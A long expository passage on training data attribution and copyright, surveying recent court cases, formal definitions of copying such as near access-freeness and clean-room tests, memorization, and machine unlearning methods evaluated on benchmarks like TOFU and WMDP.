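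Earlier that month, the High Court in London ruled on Stable Diffusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that the model was not one because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. In December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

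The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Munich court had evidence that the models could reproduce particular lyrics, while the London case proceeded on the basis that the weights did not store the photographs. A model may contain some works and not others, so neither finding can be extended to every work in a training set. The courts also applied different laws.

In the United States, the Southern District of New York (2025) touched on the same question when considering whether OpenAI and Microsoft could be liable for their users' infringement. It noted that, according to the complaints, the companies had created the "tangible medium" on which the plaintiffs' works were "recorded". The court was describing the plaintiffs' allegations there, not finding that the models contain copies.

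In the same opinion, Stein was cautious about inferring from outputs what happened in training. The New York Times argued that OpenAI must have stripped bylines and copyright notices from its articles during training, because these were missing from the text that ChatGPT reproduced. Stein was not persuaded, because the outputs were only excerpts and the notices could have remained in the training data without appearing in them. A similar claim by the Daily News and other papers survived because their complaint described the software that had allegedly removed the notices.

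### Training copies in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

A developer can infringe copyright in training even if the finished system outputs none of the protected text. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judicial opinions, which are not under copyright. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos as training data, each pairing a legal question with passages that answered it well or badly. The contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for the company's Westlaw service.

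Headnotes and opinions often use similar language, so resemblance to a headnote alone did not prove that a memo question came from it. ROSS's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed significantly from the opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the headnotes, questions, and opinions and concluded that no reasonable juror could deny copying for 2,243 of those headnotes.

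The harder question was whether copyright protected anything in the headnotes. Bibas, sitting in the District of Delaware, had left much of the case for a jury in 2023, but decided these issues for Thomson Reuters in February 2025. In the later opinion, he compared an editor to a sculptor, who creates something by choosing what to cut away. On this view, even a headnote that quotes an opinion word for word can be original, because the editor chose which words mattered.

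The appeals court agreed with the result on September 29, 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the headnotes had the "creative spark" that copyright requires. Authors Alliance objects in the title of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that "The Court Gets Merger Wrong".

The facts partly support that objection. Thomson Reuters tells its editors to state the law accurately, keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's language, which leaves few ways to write a headnote. But the 2,243 headnotes differed clearly from the opinions, so there were at least two ways to state each point. That is a reason to reject merger for most of the headnotes, though it is also consistent with thin protection, which would still cover questions almost identical to them.

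The court also rejected ROSS's defence of fair use, which allows some copying of protected expression. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the work's market. Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026) reports the court's findings that ROSS's use was highly commercial and did little to transform the headnotes, that ROSS copied a substantial amount, and that its use harmed the market for Thomson Reuters's work. ROSS had advertised its product as a direct competitor to Westlaw.

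The ruling may not apply to chatbots. Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, because it created no new text. In June 2025, two federal judges in California had found that training language models on books was fair use, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Lawyers still expect opponents of other AI companies to rely on the ROSS ruling, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

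### The OpenAI cases at summary judgment

The New York litigation has moved beyond the pleading stage. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organizations each asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. OpenAI also filed a motion in the authors' case, which includes Martin's claims. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on November 2 that Stein had not ruled, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* still listed no decision in late November.

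PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI found 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one in 830,000, while the publishers point to 10.8 million articles taken. The low number of reproductions supports OpenAI's claim that people rarely use ChatGPT to obtain articles, but it does not show how many works OpenAI copied for training. A count of verbatim text would also miss summaries like the one of *A Game of Thrones*.

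Text in a chatbot's answer may also come from outside the model. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked the court in October for permission to file a brief supporting neither side. According to Rijo, the foundation argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. When a chatbot retrieves an article this way, its answer can match the article word for word even if the model didn't memorize it in training.

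## Where attribution and the legal tests agree and differ

A court in a copyright case and a researcher using an attribution method both have an output that resembles an earlier work and want to know what came from that work. The three steps of the *Altai* test, which US courts use to compare software, have only rough counterparts in attribution research.

### Matching the steps

Abstraction resembles choosing a query. With the baker's program from the previous section, a researcher could trace the exact line "The rye is sulking. Bake six fewer." or use a method such as Concept Influence to trace a direction in the model's activations that represents sales forecasting in general. Tracing the exact line would probably lead to documents that contain it, while tracing the direction would probably lead to textbooks on forecasting. A researcher can therefore change the answer by changing the level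 of abstraction, just as a judge can.

As Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022) point out in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, a judge applies abstraction to the original work to find which parts its author owns. An attribution query describes something the model does. The query also has to be measurable, and some levels of abstraction that matter in court may not be. For example, the order in which nine modules call one another may not correspond to any direction that a probe can find. A judge also has to justify the result by considering how much freedom the author had, while nothing in the influence formula makes one query more correct than another.

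Filtration removes the parts of a work that its author doesn't own. The closest technical equivalent is to subtract whatever a model would have produced without the work. Suppose only one local history gives the year a village sold its church bell. A model trained on the book gives the right year a probability of 0.9, and a model trained without it gives that year 0.001. With the second model as the reference, the book's contribution is log₂(0.9 / 0.001), or about 10 bits, by Morris and colleagues' formula, but a court would filter out the year completely because it is a fact.

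A song lyric that appears on a thousand websites produces the opposite error. Subtraction removes whatever other training data can supply, so it leaves nothing of the lyric, which a model trained without the songwriter's own site would recite just as well. A court would keep nearly all of the lyric, because filtration removes only what copyright doesn't protect.

Copyright protection can also change after a model is trained. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that courts filter out a work's unprotected elements as of the date of the alleged infringement. An interface can lose protection once it becomes an industry standard, and a fictional character can gain protection as its author develops it.

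Comparison is closest to measuring content overlap, since both set two works side by side. Researchers usually look for long runs of identical words. This suits works with thin protection, where only near-identical copying infringes. When a work has thick protection, an output can infringe without sharing any such run. Haviv and colleagues give the example of a generated picture of Super Mario, which can infringe if he is clearly recognizable, even if his pose and the picture's style match no training image.

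### What attribution can prove

Attribution is most useful before these steps, when the question is whether the defendant copied from the work at all. In a 1970 case about greeting cards, a US appeals court wrote that the similarity "must have been caused by the defendant's having copied" the owner's work. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) opens with that passage. Retraining a model without the work tests this kind of causal claim.

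The legal question differs from a leave-one-out effect. Someone who copies a poem from a stolen notebook can't escape liability by showing that the library had the same poem. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) quotes Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who say it is no defence "that you would have copied the work from somewhere else".

Attribution can support a claim of copying better than it can refute one. If a model stops producing a passage after researchers take a work and everything derived from it out of the training data, that is strong evidence of copying. If the model still produces the passage after they remove only one document, it may have learned the passage from another copy. In many AI cases, the developer's training records would be a simpler way to establish whether copying occurred. Attribution would help most with a short or conventional passage that the model might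 have produced by coincidence.

Attribution can't show whether copyright protected the copied part, because the influence formula doesn't depend on who owns a text. If the copyright in a poem expires on December 31, a model's influence scores for it are the same on January 1, even though anyone may now copy the poem.

Two experts have drawn opposite lessons from attribution decay, the finding that removing any one source changes a generated image less as the training set grows. Gifford, one of the study's two authors, told MIT that the models "are creative" and that their outputs raise questions about fair use and how authors get paid. Gifford also wants companies to use the study's methods to show that their outputs aren't derivatives of particular people's work. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, sees the study as a reason to think that attribution "will fail for interesting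 models". If it does, courts would need other ways to assess copying.

Grimmelmann's reading is easier to defend, because an image that a model can still produce after any single source is removed from its training data may be a copy of something found in several sources. Under Gifford's proposal, a company could certify an output as unattributable even if it copied a widely reproduced photograph.

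### Four test cases

The table shows what the evidence so far would lead one to expect for four kinds of output, and how US law would lean.

| Output | Effect of removing one document | Effect of removing everything derived from the source | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact found in one source | Large | Large | No infringement |
| A lyric found on a thousand websites | Almost none | Large | Infringement, unless a defence such as fair use applies |
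| An artist's style | Almost none | Depends on how many other artists work in that style | No infringement |
| A novel's plot retold in new words | Probably small | Large for unusual events, small for stock ones | Possible infringement if the retelling is detailed |

The fact gives the clearest attribution result but the weakest legal claim. Many of the facts in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests survived the removal of their sources, perhaps because the models could guess them. The year of the church bell sale would be much harder to guess, but whoever discovered it still wouldn't own it, however much work that took. Scheffler and colleagues note that most courts treat even made-up entries, such as those planted in the telephone directory in *Feist*, as facts and don't protect them.

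To show that a model depends on the lyric, a researcher would have to remove all thousand copies, along with misheard versions and articles that quote a verse. The number of copies doesn't affect who owns the song, and Haviv and colleagues stress that popularity alone doesn't end protection. The length of the copied text does affect protection. *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a court let a company use the line "You've Got to Stand for Something" from a song because it had become a cliché. Attribution might trace that line to the song just as it would trace a whole verse.

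The most useful test for a style would be to remove all of one artist's pictures from the training data. If the model could no longer imitate the artist, the style probably came from those pictures. The artist would still have no claim to the style itself, since Hacohen and colleagues list style with ideas, functions and methods as things copyright does not protect.

The test could also miss an artist's real influence on the output. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) reproduces an image from a model trained on art by 744 people, next to the versions produced when each artist is excluded in turn. Each time, the other 743 artists remained, and some may have painted much like the one excluded. The legal answer would change if the output copied a particular painting. The copies the developer made for training are a separate legal question.

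The retold plot is the hardest case. A model can learn a famous novel's plot from reviews, study guides and fan sites without training on the novel itself. It could still infringe because, as Hacohen and colleagues point out, training on many derivatives of a work can lead a model to produce another derivative. An influence scan might then identify a study guide but not the novel.

A researcher could learn more by contrasting correct and incorrect sentences, as in the grammar studies. For example, they might compare a sentence in which Atticus defends Tom Robinson with one in which he prosecutes him. Repeating this for dozens of events would show which ones the model learned from texts about *To Kill a Mockingbird* and which it could guess from other courtroom stories. The events it could guess are probably stock elements, so the method would come fairly close to filtration. A court would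 still have to decide whether the remaining events, in that order and with those characters, amount to protected expression.

### Near access-freeness and the clean room

Several groups have tried to turn parts of copyright law into mathematical definitions. Vyas and colleagues begin with the rule that a defendant must have had access to the work. For each copyrighted work, they imagine a "safe" model trained without access to it. The real model is k-near access-free if, for each of these works and for every prompt x and output y,

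p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × s(y | x)

Here p is the probability under the real model and s the probability under the safe one. If the safe model would produce a given passage by accident once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, and k is 10, the real model will produce it at most once in 2⁹⁰ attempts.

They also describe how to build a model that stays close to the safe ones. A developer splits the training data in two and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half will hardly ever produce it, so the combined model will hardly ever produce it either. But a lyric on a thousand websites will almost certainly be in both halves, so the combined model could still reproduce it.

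A deeper weakness is that the definition allows verbatim copying, as Cohen proves. Suppose k is 1 and the safe model answers every prompt by flipping a coin and printing 0 or 1. The real model may then print the correct bit of the training data every time, since a probability of 1 is only twice the safe model's one half. Because the definition limits only what the model can reveal in a single answer, a user could recover the whole dataset by asking for each bit in turn.

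No developer would build that model, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice. But repeated prompting also works on more realistic models. Cohen describes an attack on a variant of the method for image generators. The attacker repeatedly prompted the model with a picture's original caption and kept the closest result, which raised the chance of a copy from 0.40% to 13.64%.

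Cohen's own definition borrows the idea of a clean room from software development, where programmers write a replacement without seeing the original code, as Altai's did. The definition protects users who aren't trying to copy:

1. Take a copyrighted work, remove it and everything that stems from it from the training data, and train a model on the rest.
2. Call a user β-blameless if, for any work removed in this way, the user of that clean-room model would copy it, or any protected work that the original data gave no access to, with a probability of at most β.
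3. Call the training method (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user of the real model copies a protected work with a probability of at most κ.

Removing everything that stems from a work avoids the main problem with leave-one-out effects, because it removes all thousand copies of the lyric at once. But the definition assumes that someone knows which items stem from which works.

Cohen proves that developers can meet the definition with differentially private training, which limits how much any one item can affect the finished model. The proof requires a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item stems from any copyrighted work. The user's risk of copying, κ, is then roughly e^ε × N × β, where ε measures how much one item can affect the model, N is the number of copyrighted works represented in the data, and β is the user's clean-room risk. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, a user who accepts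 a one in ten risk of copying needs a clean-room risk of about one in 300 million. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve between one in a million and one in a billion, so even a user who accepts a high risk of copying could barely meet the requirement.

The requirements are also hard to meet. Cohen acknowledges that nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless, and that building a golden dataset large enough for pretraining is "hopeless". Cohen suggests a simpler rule: the model's provider should pay for infringement if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Expert witnesses could examine the data and count how often the work appears.

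Saha, Huang and colleagues, in *The Access–Similarity Lens*, propose tests of the model itself. For access, a plaintiff tries to detect whether the model trained on anything that shares protected expression with their work, while keeping false accusations rare. For similarity, the plaintiff tries to reconstruct the work from the model. Plaintiffs can use these tests to check a developer's claims, which Saha and colleagues say isn't possible with near access-freeness or the clean-room definition. But the tests assume that someone has identified the shared protected expression, and they use a numerical distance in place of substantial similarity.

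### Measuring similarity and originality

Scheffler and colleagues formalize the comparison step as a contest between two computer programs. The plaintiff writes the shortest program they can, P, that produces the disputed work using the original. The defendant writes a program, R, that produces the same work without the protected parts of the original. Both programs can freely use background material that the parties agree is unprotected. The similarity of the two works is then

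cost of R − cost of P

where the cost is the length of the program in bits plus the logarithm of its running time.

Suppose a competitor's baking program contains the line about the sulking rye. R must spell out all 35 characters, which takes 280 bits at eight bits each. P can copy the line from the baker's program with a short instruction of perhaps 40 bits, so the line adds about 240 bits of similarity. The rule for rounding up to full trays adds nothing, because it is in the background for both programs. The method also handles merger. If there are only four sensible ways to write a line, R needs two bits to choose one, so the line can add at most two bits of similarity.

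The results match the rulings in the cases that Scheffler and colleagues examined. In *Feist*, 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in the competitor's directory were identical to the original ones, but the similarity is close to zero because both programs can take the names and numbers from the background.

The main weakness is that the parties must agree on what is unprotected before they can calculate anything, and this is often what they are arguing about. The method can therefore be used only after the hardest part of the *Altai* test is over. Nobody can compute the shortest possible programs in general, so Scheffler and colleagues recommend using the best ones the parties can write. They leave courts to decide how much similarity is too much. The measure also doesn't account for where a work came from, so someone who composed Keats's ode independently would get the same score as someone who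 copied it.

Hacohen and colleagues try to help with filtration. Image and language models tend to reproduce whatever is common in their training data, so an element that a model readily fills in is probably generic and weakly protected. When they hid a dog sitting on a bench, Stable Diffusion filled the gap with more of the bench. When they hid the apple in René Magritte's painting *The Son of Man*, it generated men's faces. By this measure the bench is generic and the apple is original, which seems right.

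The measure is less reliable for text. GPT-2 completed "put words in someone's" with "mouth" at a probability of 0.74, but after "play it by" it gave "yourself" a higher probability than "ear", although that idiom is just as clichéd. Rating original text as generic would be a more serious error. A model can easily complete a lyric it has seen a thousand times, so the measure would treat the lyric's protection as weak. Hacohen and colleagues suggest that developers may have to remove duplicates and pirated copies to make the data reflect the culture accurately. That would help with exact copies, but a lyric that many articles quote would still look more generic than an obscure one.

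*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses AI models for all three steps of the *Altai* test. One model describes the composition, colors and themes of two pictures, and another removes whatever is generic. Three more score the similarity of what remains, read one another's reasons and revise their scores for up to five rounds. A final model gives a verdict.

CopyJudge matched the researchers' labels for 92% of 60 pictures of cartoon characters and 93% of 60 pictures based on famous artworks. On 4,000 pairs of images that people had rated for similarity, its accuracy was 76%. The reported scores imply that only about 27% of those pairs counted as infringing, so 76% is a weak result; a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 73% of the time. The labels come from similarity ratings and the researchers' selections, not from court rulings, so even perfect accuracy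 would not show that the system decides cases as judges do.

### Is a memorized work a copy?

Legal scholars and computer scientists also disagree about what follows from showing that a model memorized a work. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) call a work memorized if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. They argue that the model is then a "copy" of the work in the legal sense. US law defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive or reproduce a work, including with a machine's help.

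Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish memorization from other learning, since models also generalize from large amounts of data. They say memorization happens during training, so a model can contain a copy before anyone prompts it.

Haviv and colleagues argue that a model can infringe without memorizing, for example by drawing a recognizable Super Mario without reproducing any training image. They also argue that memorization doesn't always infringe, because much of what models memorize, such as telephone numbers and stock phrases, is unprotected.

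They also argue that extracting a work doesn't prove the model contains a copy. An encrypted file holds as much information as an ordinary one, but it arguably isn't a copy if nobody has the key. Scientists can partly reconstruct a picture from brain scans of a person looking at it, but this doesn't mean the brain contains a copy. People who extract text often supply some of it themselves, as when researchers recovered passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting a model with other passages from the book.

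The comparison with encryption is unconvincing when a whole book can be extracted, as with the first Harry Potter novel. A model that had never learned the novel's text could not continue it to the end, whatever the prompt. The comparison is much more convincing for memorized passages that the model would almost never generate.

The two positions are also less opposed than they seem, because one is mainly about whether a model is a copy and the other about whether anyone has infringed. Feist's directory contained copies of thousands of listings but did not infringe, and the same could be true of a model that had memorized those listings.

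Haviv and colleagues want researchers to judge outputs by whether they are substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across different prompts, and whether it would arise "without access to the original work". Attribution could help with the last of these, but only if researchers also remove the copies, summaries and other works derived from the original.

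In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Cooper and Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who formerly represented AI companies in copyright cases, note that US courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of what it memorized. They expect judges to find a copy of a particular work only if the work is "straightforward to extract", a result they consider unsatisfying as policy.

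Under that approach, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of the Harry Potter novel but not of passages that no feasible number of attempts could extract, even though Cooper's measurements count both as memorized. A plaintiff would also have little need for attribution. For the much-copied lyric, it would be enough to show that the model readily produces the words and that coincidence can't explain the match, without identifying the websites it learned them from.

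## Using attribution to remove content while keeping skills

Developers sometimes want to remove something a trained model has learned, such as a private address, a copyrighted passage or knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Unlearning means changing the model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on the relevant data. Attribution seems well suited to this because a method that estimates each example's contribution might also help to subtract that contribution.

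The usual standard for success is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Researchers call that data the forget set and the rest the retain set. Because training is partly random, they compare the range of models that unlearning might produce with the range that retraining might produce. In the definition that Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, start from, the following must hold for every set O of possible models:

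Pr[unlearned model is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in O] + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are close to zero, nobody could reliably tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Researchers can't check this directly for millions of weights, so they compare the models' outputs.

Which texts belong in the forget set depends on the request. Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment showed that to stop a model reciting a passage, a developer has to find near-copies of the passage too. Nadkarni and colleagues found that making a model forget a fact may also require removing text that never states the fact.

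Removing an ability is a different problem, because there may be no list of documents to delete. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* that developers often don't know which training data produced a capability. The forget set is then only a sample of the unwanted behaviour, and the aim is to suppress that behaviour whatever its source.

### A single step from the influence formula

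The influence formula already predicts how the weights would move if an example were missing. McKinney and colleagues use the same calculation to edit the model, in a method called K-FADE:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the forget set, ∇L_F.
2. Use K-FAC to estimate a curvature matrix G, which records how much the model's predictions on retained text change as the weights move.
3. Change the weights from θ to θ + η(G + λI)⁻¹∇L_F, where η is the step size and λ is the damping.

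A small change d in the weights shifts the predictions on retained text by about ½dᵀGd. Among small changes that shift those predictions equally, the K-FADE step raises the loss on the forget set the most. It moves the weights furthest in directions that barely affect predictions on the retained text.

The two-weight model shows why the curvature should come from the retained data. With ten copies of the unique example, b is 4.545. The curvature along b is 0.11 when measured on all the data, so a step with η = 1 and no extra damping lowers b by only 0.41. When the copies are excluded, only the penalty contributes to the curvature, which falls to 0.01, and the same step takes b exactly to zero, as retraining would. If the developer finds only nine of the ten copies, even retraining without those nine leaves b at 2.5.

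The step is exact here because the loss is quadratic. In a neural network the curvature changes as the weights move, and McKinney and colleagues offer no guarantee that the result resembles a retrained model. Still, in their tests on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, one step balanced imitating the retrained model and preserving other knowledge better than earlier methods did. K-FADE also suppressed answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to dangerous weapons, without much loss of general knowledge or fluency.

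### Predicting what a retrained model would answer

A simpler way to unlearn is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to raise the loss on the forget set. The difficulty is knowing when to stop. A retrained model might still do well on a forgotten example, because it can generalize from similar ones that remain. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. Their method, datamodel matching, estimates a target for each example:

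1. Train many models on random subsets of the data, and use regression to estimate βᵢ(x), the effect of training example i on the output for x.
2. Predict the retrained model's output by subtracting the effects of the forget set F from the current output f(x): h(x) = f(x) − Σ βᵢ(x), summed over every i in F.
3. Fine-tune the original model to produce h(x) for the forget set and a small sample of the retained data.

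In tests on image classifiers, fine-tuning with a retrained model's true outputs as targets took less than 5% of the compute needed for full retraining. Training a new model until it reached the same quality on the forget set took more than 60%. Predicted targets worked nearly as well as true ones.

These figures exclude the first step. Georgiev and colleagues treat it as a one-time computation because the same estimates can serve many deletion requests, but in one comparison they used between 1,000 and 40,000 retrained classifiers. Retraining a large language model that many times is infeasible. Replacing the regression with TRAK cut the computation by a factor of 1,000 but made the unlearning less accurate.

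They also tried to predict the targets from memorization scores alone, which measure only each example's effect on the model's prediction for that same example. This worked for random forget sets but much less well for sets of related images, which also affect the model's predictions on one another. Real removal requests usually concern related data, such as all the photographs of one person, so a developer needs to know how the examples interact.

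### Using attribution as a reward

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for separate targets by aiming for an attribution score of zero on every answer. Its method, DareU, trains a small classifier to predict which data owner's text an answer came from. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that the classifier doesn't assign to the owner who wants their data removed. A penalty keeps the model's behaviour on retained data close to the original.

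One test question is which book by an invented author, Edward Patrick Sullivan, most reflects his father's work as a radiologist. The original model gives the right title, *Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle*. A model retrained without the fact can still write a plausible answer, but it makes up the title, *The X-Ray of Shadows*. A collapsed model that just repeats "keen" would score better on the gradient ascent objective, because it gives the right answer an even lower probability than the retrained model does.

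The table shows results for Llama 2 7B after Lu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 4,000 question-answer pairs from TOFU and then tried to remove 400 of them. Each score is the share of the reference answer's words that the model repeats in the same order.

| Model | Forgotten answers | Retained answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.908 | 0.901 |
| Retrained without the 400 | 0.381 | 0.917 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.001 |
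| Trained to say "I don't know" | 0.028 | 0.804 |
| DareU | 0.407 | 0.797 |

The best score for forgotten answers is the one closest to 0.381, not the lowest, because even a model that has never seen an answer can repeat many of its words. The question supplies some of them. Gradient ascent left the model unable to answer anything. DareU came close to the retrained model on the forgotten answers, but its score on the retained ones fell by about a tenth.

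DareU did less well at removing 400 scientific abstracts. The model's score on the abstracts fell from 0.825 to 0.456, while the retrained model scored 0.172. Lu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell that the abstracts had been in the training data, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack scored 0.91 on the original model, 0.88 after DareU and 0.58 on the retrained model, so most of the evidence of training remained after DareU.

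The reward's design may help explain this. The classifier is given only the answer, so it measures content overlap rather than whether the owner's data caused the answer. A model can earn the reward by avoiding recognizable wording while its weights still hold the text. Both tests also involved content learned in fine-tuning, where "retraining" on TOFU took about 20 minutes. Facts that appear on thousands of pages in the pretraining data are likely to be much harder to remove.

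### Choosing which data to forget

Attribution can also help build the forget set. Quirke and colleagues tried this with biosecurity knowledge in a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered such material out of its earlier training. They fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, mostly from text associated with WMDP, and used MAGIC to score every token by its influence on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random.

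The scores clearly identified tokens that mattered more than others. But a rise of 0.062 means the typical probability of a right answer fell by only about 6%, so deleting a tenth of the tokens was far from enough to remove the ability. This is to be expected if many parts of the data support the skill.

A forget set can also contain examples that the model needs for other tasks. The influence formula can help identify them if the query is the average loss over the whole dataset. *GUARD* (2025), a paper on unlearning guided by attribution, describes this conventional calculation as background.

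Removing an example with a large positive score is likely to hurt the model's general performance more than removing one that scores near zero.

### Removing weights that little else uses

The curvature-based edit by Merullo and colleagues needs no forget set, because it deletes the weight components that ordinary text uses least. They compared it with BalancedSubnet, an established method that uses examples of memorized and ordinary text to learn which weights to switch off. They also tried truncated SVD, a standard compression technique that drops the smallest components of a weight matrix without measuring curvature. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter model still completed memorized text exactly.

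| Edit | Training passages | Historical quotations | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Truncated SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet was trained on passages like those in the first column, but not on quotations. It suppressed the first kind of text and left most quotations intact, whereas the other two edits reduced both. It also used gradient ascent, and the edited model mostly produced nonsense when prompted with memorized text.

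The curvature edit had little advantage over truncated SVD, a simpler compression technique, in this model. The gap was wider in a 1-billion-parameter model, which still completed 28% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 40% after truncated SVD.

Merullo and colleagues also edited an image classifier that had memorized wrong labels for a tenth of its training images. After the edit, it gave the memorized label to 3.5% of those images, down from 82%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier could already recognize most of the mislabelled images, but the memorized labels had been overriding that skill.

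The edit suits a developer who wants a model to recite less in general. It can't remove one novel and leave another, and it also weakens arithmetic and recall of rare facts.

### When the same text teaches and is memorized

Removing memorized text is easiest when it is unrelated to the rest of the data. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 others repeated 128 times each. In a second dataset, they attached strings of random tokens to the 100 repeated stories. They then tried to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the memorized text. This harmed the model's general performance more when the text was a natural story than when it contained a random string.

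Natural stories share vocabulary, grammar and plots with the rest of the training data, so a model can memorize them using the same neurons it uses for that data. Ghosal and colleagues prove for a simplified network that training doesn't settle on a solution that keeps memorization separate when the network could reuse general features. Models trained with the repeated stories also predicted new stories better than models trained without them, so deleting the repeated stories would have removed some skill as well.

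Training a reserved group of neurons only on repeated text, and the rest only on other text, failed as a remedy in two ways. The general neurons learned less because the repeated stories didn't update them. They also adapted to the presence of the reserved neurons, so removing those neurons made the model worse.

Memorization sinks solve both problems by letting all text update most of the neurons:

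1. Keep 70% of the neurons in each multilayer perceptron layer active for all text, and reserve the other 30% as sinks.
2. Give every training sequence an identifier that switches on its own fixed selection of sinks.
3. Switch off all the sinks after training.

Training on other text tends to erase a particular story's wording from the shared neurons but preserves what many stories have in common. A story's sinks are inactive for most other text, so the memorized wording builds up there.

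With the sinks off, the small model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about two-thirds that of a model that had not memorized them. Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters mostly on web text. The sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories without harming performance on the new ones.

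The method depends on giving copies of the same content the same identifier. It still worked when 10% of repetitions had the wrong identifier, but it worked much less well at 50%. Reworded copies of a news report would presumably need the same identifier too, so someone has to decide before training what counts as the same content.

Removing the sinks may also work better for text with many copies than for rare text. In Pythia models, Eichin and colleagues found that training on other data tends to undo the memorization of passages that occur more than five times, but on average has almost no such effect on memorized passages that occur five times or fewer. If training on other text doesn't erase a rare passage from the shared neurons, the passage may remain there after the sinks are removed. This could happen with a private detail that appears only once or twice.

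### Whether the content comes back

An unlearned model may recover what it lost if someone trains it further, even on other material. McKinney and colleagues found that fine-tuning on various datasets weakened the effect of K-FADE. Adding the saved weight change again often restored the effect, more reliably than with other methods. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could repeat this step with little computation after each fine-tuning run. The step offers no protection once the weights are public, because a person trying to recover the content would skip it.

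Merullo and colleagues expect that text suppressed by their curvature edit would also resurface after further tuning, and they do not claim to have removed it. Changing the position of the prompts recovered some of it. This change raised the average length of the recited text from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens in models given the curvature edit, and from 4.6 to 9.8 in those edited with BalancedSubnet. Ghosal and colleagues have not yet tested memorization sinks against deliberate attempts to extract text.

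### Removing data without preventing similar outputs

Some of these methods try to approximate the retrained model, or at least its outputs, while others only try to suppress unwanted text or behaviour. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that even perfect retraining may not achieve what people want from unlearning. They distinguish removing the influence of particular training data from suppressing particular outputs, and doing one does not guarantee the other.

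A model retrained without someone's phone number could still generate it, because it has learned from other examples what phone numbers look like. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, with no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw him because the data included people's own photographs of the character, for instance from Disney World.

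A developer could remove more, but it is hard to say how much. For example, it is unclear whether a forget set meant to prevent pictures of Spider-Man should include people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything about spiders, comic books and the colors red and blue might work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody objected to. Suppression is difficult too, because a filter has to be able to recognize Spider-Man to block him. Users can also supply the missing information in the prompt, and the model can then reason with it as if it had never been removed.

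Other experiments support the objection. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, retrained image generators without a random 40% of their data. Starting from the same noise, the retrained models produced pictures strikingly similar to those from the original models. But a random deletion leaves plenty of examples of every common subject, so this doesn't show the effect of removing one subject thoroughly.

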